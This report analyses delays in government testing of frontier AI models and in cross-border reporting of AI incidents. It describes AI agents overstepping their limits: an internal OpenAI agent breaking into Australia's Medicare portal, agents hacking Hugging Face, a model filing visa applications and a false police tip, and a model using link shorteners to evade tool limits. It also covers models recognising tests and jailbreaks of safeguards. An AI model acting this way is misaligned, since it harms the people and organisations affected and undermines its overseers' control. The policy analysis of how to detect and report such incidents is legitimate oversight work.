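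When a model can find flaws that nobody knows about, it is reasonable for a government to secure its own systems first. If American agencies get the model a few weeks early, they can repair their networks before anyone else can use it to attack them. This reasoning fits Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations could use, but it fits badly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models too. Once such models are on sale, withholding special access from an allied government's testers doesn't stop attackers from using them.

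The policy had not always kept the British out. AISI and the US government had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release on 3 September, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing. American agencies may have examined Fable 5 and Astra first, but the British tests still took place around the time of release, and the September request broke with that practice.

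Britain sought a reversal mostly in private. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Reuters, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), interpreted this as a sign that the US was softening its position, two days after a White House task force had told developers to report security incidents. Neither the White House nor the two companies had commented.

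British ministers then pressed for more rules. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) previewed a speech in which Narayan would say that the developers could not regulate themselves. Narayan also planned to amend a cybersecurity bill to give operators of critical infrastructure stricter duties to report AI-related breaches. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards. None of these measures would require an American company to give AISI a model.

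### What AISI's access rests on

AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute depends on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. Even a British law might not help much if an American order forbade the company to comply, since the developer, its staff and its computers are mostly under American jurisdiction.

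American testing also began with voluntary agreements. CAISI signed its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and later renegotiated them. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June executive order invites developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay away. No comparable threat backs AISI's requests in Britain.

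The review process that American officials discussed with companies in August would apply only to closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It would leave out open-weight models, including those of American companies. The government's influence over closed models extends beyond testing. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a report that developers' lists of early-access partners now need official approval, although the White House calls participation voluntary.

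### What the access yields

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming a real one. It tested models released in 2026 at different stages of their life cycles.

| Model | Release | AISI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Tested the safeguards in the weeks before release |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to partners | Tested hacking in July, after release |
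| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to partners | No test before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in release week; published range results on 1 December |

In a joint effort before Fable 5's release, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers then found a narrow jailbreak, either just before the launch or within three days of it. The two governments had either missed this sort of flaw or not thought it worth reporting, but it led one of them to order a shutdown.

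AISI's test of Mythos 5 was more troubling. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's hacking safeguards switched off and with internet access, which AISI then normally allowed. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its report on 4 August, eight weeks after the release, and has since stopped allowing internet access by default. The test showed how the model behaved as well as what it could do, partly because AISI had contained it poorly.

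The range results show how quickly hacking ability was growing. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had shown to selected partners, became the first to beat AISI's small and weakly defended network. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models ran without safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over that network.

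OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "critical" when it released the model, and AISI's test confirmed the danger. The public learned of this result 89 days after the release, though AISI may have told OpenAI and other governments much sooner. The confirmation is still valuable because a company's rating of its own product is weaker evidence than a test by someone else.

### How long each episode took

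| Interval | June order | September request |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | At most 3 days from release to the government's awareness | At least 40 days from Mythos 5.1's launch before AISI could receive it with American approval |
| Response | At most 3 days from awareness to shutdown; 18 more to the end of the order | 17 days from the press report to the reversal |

The detection figure for June makes the government look faster than it probably was. The weakness in Fable 5's safeguards probably existed while official testers were examining them before launch, in which case detection took weeks. The response figure is more reliable, because the government cannot have learned of a flaw in the released model more than three days before the shutdown, and Anthropic complied the same evening it received the order. If Amazon's report concerned the released version, it must also have reached officials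 within those three days.

No authority announced a danger in Mythos 5.1 in September, so detection latency cannot be measured, but the time AISI went without a chance to find one can be. The often-quoted figure of 17 days runs from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The model had been in use since 1 September, however, so AISI waited at least 40 days, and it is not public when, or whether, Anthropic then supplied it. American testers had the model throughout. If they had found something alarming, they might have found it quickly, but Washington would have decided when to tell Britain.

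Making one tester wait for another can delay the discovery of a danger until after a model's release. Suppose American agencies need 20 days to test a model, AISI needs 15, and the developer plans to release it on day 25. If both start at once, AISI finishes ten days before release. If AISI starts only when the Americans finish, its results arrive ten days after release. Now suppose each has a 60% chance of noticing a certain danger, independent of the other. The chance that at least one notices it before release is 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) if both start at once, but only 60% if the Americans go first. The benefit of a second tester is probably smaller in practice, because the two share methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that American evaluators also use Inspect, AISI's testing software.

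Advocates of a single international body can cite the June order as proof that an authority with legal power over a developer can stop a model within days. But Commerce acted that quickly by skipping the consultation that an international body's members would almost certainly demand. The body would also face the problem AISI met in September, because its inspectors would be foreigners under American export law. Unless the United States had bound itself in advance to let them in, a letter like the one of 12 June could shut them out too.

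## Reporting AI incidents across borders: the Australian Medicare breach and after

A government that cannot test a foreign model may still learn what the model can do from an incident, if somebody reports it. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach in September. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so testing those models might not have revealed how it would behave.

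### How the news reached Canberra

In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened. The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to Medicare's statistics service, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

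| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for security tip-offs |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability is real |
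| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach |

Australia's AI Safety Institute therefore heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of it for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. The news then took nine days to pass from one part of the Australian government to another. Australia's membership in the Network of AI safety institutes made no visible difference, since the news came from OpenAI through Services Australia.

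Detection latency was 84 days, from the break-in to when Services Australia read the email. Notification latency was 29 days to the email, or 38 days to when the officials responsible for AI and cybersecurity heard about the breach. The two intervals overlap for the month when OpenAI knew about it but no Australian authority did. Both figures are minimums, because the agent could probably have broken into such a server before 19 June and OpenAI may have noticed the breach before recording it.

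OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach after a different breach led it to search its records of past training and testing for similar cases. In July its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI did not confirm this until five days after Hugging Face had made it public, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Without Hugging Face's discovery, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

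### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give the Australians a full account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that waiting had been a mistake and that it was better "to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

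Services Australia could check OpenAI's claim faster than OpenAI could. It began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day, while already securing the server. A two-line warning in August would have let it close the hole almost a month earlier. A company does have some reason to check before it warns anyone, because reporting every suspicious log entry would waste the recipients' time, and OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

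The Australian side also lost time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post drawing on the Guardian's reporting, says that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. The post also says that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's Sam Altman earlier that month.

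OpenAI had no AI-specific duty to tell Australia anything. Australia's data breach rules mostly require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which is of little use when that organisation does not know about the intrusion. On 6 October, mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents was still under consideration. OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing that they would welcome it.

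Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. He also raised it in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government then set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review of its own systems and began examining whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also promised money for the country's cyber defences and a local response team (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*).

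### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic has also learned of its models' misbehaviour mainly by searching old records. In July it disclosed three break-ins after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the software had flagged. The search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic took at least six months to notice the January break-in, while OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach in less than two months.

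In late September Anthropic found a milder set of incidents. One of its test models had submitted 20 applications for temporary US visas through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the company told the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications, and the model had not hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

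Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It sorts the incidents into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. The company says it notified every US agency involved and briefed the White House. It judges the effects minimal and does not name the organisations, partly at their request.

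Anthropic took between one and three weeks to inform the State Department after finding the applications, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to inform Services Australia. Two cases are too few to establish that American developers warn their own government sooner than foreign ones, especially since Anthropic had less to investigate and had just watched OpenAI apologise in public for being slow. The companies differed more clearly in how they delivered the news. Anthropic contacted the State Department and the White House, while OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public.

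Both companies were slow to detect the incidents. Anthropic took roughly four months to notice the May application, about twice as long as OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach. The application was in the State Department's system all that time, but an official reading it had no reason to suspect that a model had written it.

### The American demand for reports

Anthropic's disclosure prompted a declaration from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October, the task force's leaders wrote that AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm, a process they called "not optional." *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as the task force's first "action."

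The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which President Trump has called "morally binding", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It did not cite a statute, name a penalty or explain how the government would enforce the demand. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. It gave itself until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology, and assigned Emil Michael, a defence official, to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

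The demand was worded as mandatory, but its legal basis was unclear. Developers may still comply, because they have good reason to avoid angering the administration. In June the Commerce Department had cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models with a single letter. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own enforcement powers. But a foreign government cannot rely on pressure that Washington applies at its own discretion.

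On 12 November the task force discussed protecting providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, from legal consequences if they report AI-powered attacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The meeting only discussed the idea, which would not have limited the liability of OpenAI or Anthropic. Separately, Michael described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports.

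Protecting victims who report attacks makes sense if the aim is to detect dangerous models sooner, because victims such as Hugging Face sometimes notice an attack before the model's developer admits to it. But the main American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December. If it lapses, an attacked company will have one more reason to consult lawyers before warning anyone.

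### The Medicare breach under five rules

Several laws and codes now require developers to report AI incidents. The table lists the main ones and shows whether each would have alerted Australia to the Medicare breach.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Would Australia have heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving the company's model, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the company becomes aware, for a cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only if the AI Office chose to share the report |
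| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authorities of the EU country where the incident happened | No |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to actual harm; a catastrophe; or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | No |
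| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
| US task force statement | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | The US government and the organisations affected | Perhaps, as the owner of the hacked system |

The EU Code comes closest to covering the case. It is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models. If OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August, 24 days before the email to Services Australia. But the deadline may not have applied, because the Act's duties concern models that a company offers in the EU, and this was an internal agent. OpenAI could also have argued that reading some program files was not a serious breach.

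Even a prompt report would have gone to Brussels. The AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement, but it does not require the Commission to warn them. The EU and Australia both belong to the Network, so their officials know whom to call, but it is unclear whether they would have called.

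Article 73 would not have applied. It covers only incidents that take place in the EU and involve high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure. Reports go to the country where the incident took place.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. But on the published facts, the breach did not meet any of the law's triggers for reporting. The agent injured nobody and caused no damage close to the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it deceived OpenAI to escape the company's controls. If the breach had met a trigger, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it. California's emergency office may pass reports on to the federal government and other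 state bodies, but the law does not mention foreign ones.

The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents the Act covers.

The task force's statement has by far the broadest trigger and the least legal force. It was not issued until October, but if OpenAI had followed its terms in August, the company would have told the US government at once. The task force also told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved". On a generous reading, that would include a foreign agency whose server an American model had hacked. But the task force said its reasons were to protect federal systems and Americans, and its statement does not mention other governments.

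None of these rules would have shortened the first 54 days, because they all depend on the developer knowing what its model has done. A same-day duty to warn Australia would have cut the 92 days to 54. Without such a duty, a single international office that received reports and had direct contact with the right people in every government might have saved only most of the nine days Australia took to pass the news around. Better monitoring inside OpenAI could have saved the most time. The company says its current systems would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff to review it urgently, and that it has since blocked live internet access in such research environments. Of the developers' many promises, these would have helped Services Australia most, but no Australian or international authority has the power to check them.

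### Why triggers that wait for harm miss dangers

The gap in California's law is a common one, according to Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten incidents. It has eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does the incident fall in an excluded field, such as military use?
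3. Is it on a short list of events that always call for escalation? These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), and loss of the developer's control.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
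6. Does containing it require several countries to act?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident on the short list goes straight to escalation. Other incidents are escalated only if they cause severe harm and spread across borders. Less serious ones that still reveal a wider risk lead to an alert, in which countries share information or offer help. The rest need no international response.

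| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian-linked websites that seed chatbots' training data with propaganda |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
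| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Gomez and colleagues object to rules that require proof of harm because the people who see a danger usually don't see the harm that follows. Suppose a model gives someone usable instructions for a weapon. The developer can find this in its logs but can't tell whether the user built anything. The police may later find the weapon, but they can't see the conversation. If the duty to report begins only with confirmed harm, the developer never has to report, and the time to prevent the attack passes. Gomez and colleagues would require a report without proof of harm when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.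 Disease-notification rules already work this way for smallpox, where a single case is enough. In the EU and Californian rules, Gomez and colleagues found only one clear trigger of this kind, California's clause on models that deceive their developers.

The team picked a small sample of ten incidents by hand to cover particular kinds of risk. It also wrote the criteria and applied them, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have reached different results. The deepfake and chatbot cases show how much depended on judgement. Neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm under the scale's written descriptions, but both ended in escalation once the team had grouped many small harms together. The exercise is good evidence that the rules have such gaps, but it can't be used to estimate how many real incidents the rules miss.

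The Medicare breach was not among the ten. If an agent that hacks a government server while researching medical spending counts as a loss of the developer's control, the breach would require immediate escalation under the third criterion. If not, it would probably still warrant an alert as a near miss, since OpenAI's agents had also got into systems belonging to the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. Either way, the breach would count under the procedure as a matter for more than one government.

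A duty to report near misses would bring in many trivial cases, and an authority that receives thousands of them may overlook a serious one. Gomez and colleagues see a similar problem with continuous harms, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, which would keep a simple reporting trigger permanently on. They suggest following the example of banks, which track routine fraud losses and raise the alarm when the losses exceed a set limit. Aviation investigates near misses without assigning blame, so that people have less reason to hide them.

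The alternative is to let developers decide which near misses matter. OpenAI made that decision about the agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Smalley and Greig report that the company concluded the activity "seemed consistent with public access" and did not meet its own criterion for disclosure. But the attempt came just before the Medicare break-in, during the same task, and an Australian official who heard about the break-in would certainly have wanted to hear about the attempt too.

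## Models that outside testers see late or never

Pre-release tests and incident reports only work if a developer deals with the authorities, and two large groups of models mostly get neither. Chinese companies publish powerful open-weight models that British and American testers first see when everyone else does. Leading developers everywhere also use new models internally before release, often without showing them to any outsider.

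### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. Customers could use it at once through Moonshot's apps and its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and the company published them that day. During the 11 days between the two releases, Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights.

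Moonshot had tried to limit the danger beforehand by removing hacking material from the training text and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to The Next Web. The filtering therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the new model still scored 48 points higher than the old one.

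Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that standard, it could release an open model as good at hacking as the strongest closed model, so the limit rises whenever an American company releases one that hacks better.

Outsiders cannot check the 9.5 points, because the test is internal and Moonshot did not release the unfiltered version. The effect may not last either. When AISI studied open-weight protein models, it found that filtering the training data worked, but the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of material). If the same is true of hacking, anyone with the weights could restore some of what Moonshot removed.

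No government institute has published a test of K3.1 Pro from before its release. Two days after the launch, Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. That was too pessimistic about testing hacking ability. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI later tested the model through the API, so AISI could in principle have started on 24 October.

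AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) came out on 8 December, 45 days after K3.1 Pro's release and 34 days after its weights were published. It compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's older ones. One of these, Doing Life, is a small company network with up-to-date machines, live antivirus software and cryptographically signed traffic. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be meaningful. Neither model completed the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has completed.

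AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. It ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot sells it, and the model refused nothing. A successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to chosen partners, whereas anyone can download K3.1 Pro.

### How soon official testers publish

The delay varies a good deal from model to model.

| Model | Release | First official results | Days |
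|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 (CAISI) | 253 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 (CAISI) | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026, to partners | 4 August 2026 (AISI) | 56 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 (AISI and CAISI) | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 (AISI) | 25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | 8 December 2026 (AISI) | 45 |

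Officials often know their results before they publish them, so these figures are upper limits on how long they took to find out. The figures also compare different kinds of results. The first results for GPT-6 Astra concerned its tendency to attack software suppliers without permission, and AISI's results on the hardest network followed two months later. Publication delays are not consistently longer for Chinese models than for American ones. But American developers sometimes give official testers a model before release. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.

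The seven-day result for Kimi K3 is the best evidence so far that two national bodies can work together quickly. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published it four days before the weights came out on 27 July. They gave the model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far it got in turning each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

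The second test, The Last Ones, was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so six or seven times in ten.

The institutes had to limit their testing to finish in a week. They ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which left a wide margin of error. They did not examine what K3 tends to do unprompted. Anzen Research, an independent safety auditor, later did and found that K3 almost always recognised that it was being tested. It also found that some of the refusals it measured came from the hosting company's filters, which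 an attacker running the weights on private computers would not face.

A more careful test can take longer than the time available. A rough answer on K3 came in time for Moonshot or the Chinese government to act on it, but a better answer on K3.1 Pro came five weeks too late. An authority that wants to influence a release needs the rough answer first, even if it then spends a month improving it.

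### The warning window

Foreign testers cannot stop an open-weight release, but they may know months ahead roughly what the next one will be able to do, because a new dangerous capability usually appears in a closed model first and an open-weight model matches it later. During this warning window, the closed model's developer can still monitor users and block harmful requests, and defenders can prepare for an open-weight model on which nobody can do either.

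Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the skill measured. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), used general benchmark scores and put K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and considers its newer results broadly consistent with that estimate. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days, or almost five months, after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

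The answer also depends on what counts as matching. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat The Last Ones, in April, and the weights of Kimi K3 were public before the end of July. If K3's one success in ten attempts is enough, the window for that attack lasted less than four months. If an open model must succeed as reliably as the best closed ones, the window was still open in late July. The lower standard is more sensible for planning, because an attacker who fails nine times can usually try again. K3 was also tested under a fixed computing budget, and AISI has found that evaluators measure more capability when they let a model work for longer.

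A government can use only what remains of the window when it learns of the capability. Suppose it learns 56 days after the closed model's release, the time AISI took to publish its first report on Mythos 5.

| Length of window | Days in total | Days left to act |
|---|---|---|
| Three months (Raschka, all skills) | 91 | 35 |
| Four months (AISI's lower figure for hacking) | 122 | 66 |
| From Mythos 5 to K3.1 Pro's weights | 148 | 92 |
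| Seven months (the upper figure for hacking) | 213 | 157 |

In the time left, defenders have to use the closed model to search important software for flaws, the software's makers have to write fixes, and hospitals, banks and town councils have to install them. Installation is the slowest step for organisations with old systems and few technical staff. A government also needs to decide which services to protect first. Thirty-five days might be enough to fix a few widely used programs, but it is very little time for a whole health service.

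Every delay in testing closed models uses up part of the same window. In September, AISI waited at least 40 days for a chance to examine Mythos 5.1 with American approval, which is 44% of a three-month window. American limits on chip sales and rental may lengthen the window by an uncertain amount, but it has been getting shorter since 2025.

A capability could appear first in an open-weight model, and the window would not help in that case. Moonshot says it aims to avoid this with hacking capabilities, but it is not bound by that statement, and not all other developers have made a similar one.

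### What China does itself

China does not belong to the Network of AI safety institutes, but its government regulates models. Public AI services there must pass content security checks before release, according to a news post by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. These checks mainly concern what a model may say to the public, so passing them reveals little about whether it can break into a network. They are also reliable only if a model behaves the same way under test as in use. Anzen Research found that K3 nearly always recognised a test, which makes this doubtful, though the same doubt applies to tests in the West.

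Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 for frontier risks, including hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. For each risk it sets "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. It resembles the safety frameworks of American developers and, like most of them, is voluntary.

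Chinese rules for emergencies are stricter than any OpenAI faced after the Medicare breach. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to Chinese authorities within an hour. But as with Australia's data breach rules, the duty falls on the organisation under attack, not the model's developer. No arrangement like the Network connects the Chinese authorities with AISI or CAISI.

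In October 2026 the government also proposed export controls on hacking tools that use AI. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, citing the risk to critical infrastructure and core government systems. If the final rules treated publishing weights as an export, China could block the open release of a model like K3.1 Pro in the days after its launch. No foreign authority has comparable power over Moonshot.

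Chinese developers have good reasons to refuse foreign testing before release. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls and which shut down two Anthropic models in June. A Chinese company that gave CAISI an early look would be giving evidence to an agency whose parent department already restricts its supply of chips. CAISI also tests for more than safety. Its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, include a "CCP alignment score", which measures how far a model follows the Chinese Communist Party. According to NIST, the score compares that model with others, including OpenAI's GPT-5. Whatever the merits of this measure, a developer in Beijing could hardly regard CAISI as neutral.

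Moonshot can also argue that its models are more open to inspection than American ones. Anybody with enough computing power can examine K3.1 Pro, while most governments have never had access to Mythos 5. The company says open weights let more organisations check and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, published a discussion of Kimi K3 that included the questions of how far open models are global public goods and how to evaluate them more responsibly.

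The argument about openness is sound for research but not for early warning, because outsiders can fully examine the model only after its release, when nobody can recall it. The objection to the tester is harder to answer, but it is about inspection by a rival, and a body with Chinese staff and partial Chinese control might overcome it.

Such a body would have been of limited use to the Network's members in October unless it also had rights over Moonshot. After the launch, it would have had the same public API access as AISI. If it had matched the pace of the Kimi K3 test, it would have had a first result on 31 October, four days before the weights came out, but AISI and CAISI could have done the same. Only Moonshot or the Chinese government could then have delayed the weights, so the advantage of a central body would be that China had agreed in advance to listen to it.

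### Models in use before release

Outside testers can at least see Chinese open-weight models from their release date, but they may never see a model that a company uses only internally. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

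The Medicare breach and the American visa applications support this, since both came from models the developers were running themselves. Developers also use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a fault in one model can affect the next before any customer has seen either. Testing shortly before release is still useful, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities that way, but it comes too late to prevent harm that occurs in the company's own laboratory.

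AISI proposes to work out good practice with developers and does not want to impose rules on them. It would also work with other technical bodies, including CAISI, which AISI now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has already attacked some companies' internal monitoring systems, at their invitation, to see what the systems miss.

The most detailed outside look at internal use came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This speed-up could be dangerous because a company whose models improve much faster than expected has less time to notice a new capability and make it safe. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining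 computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

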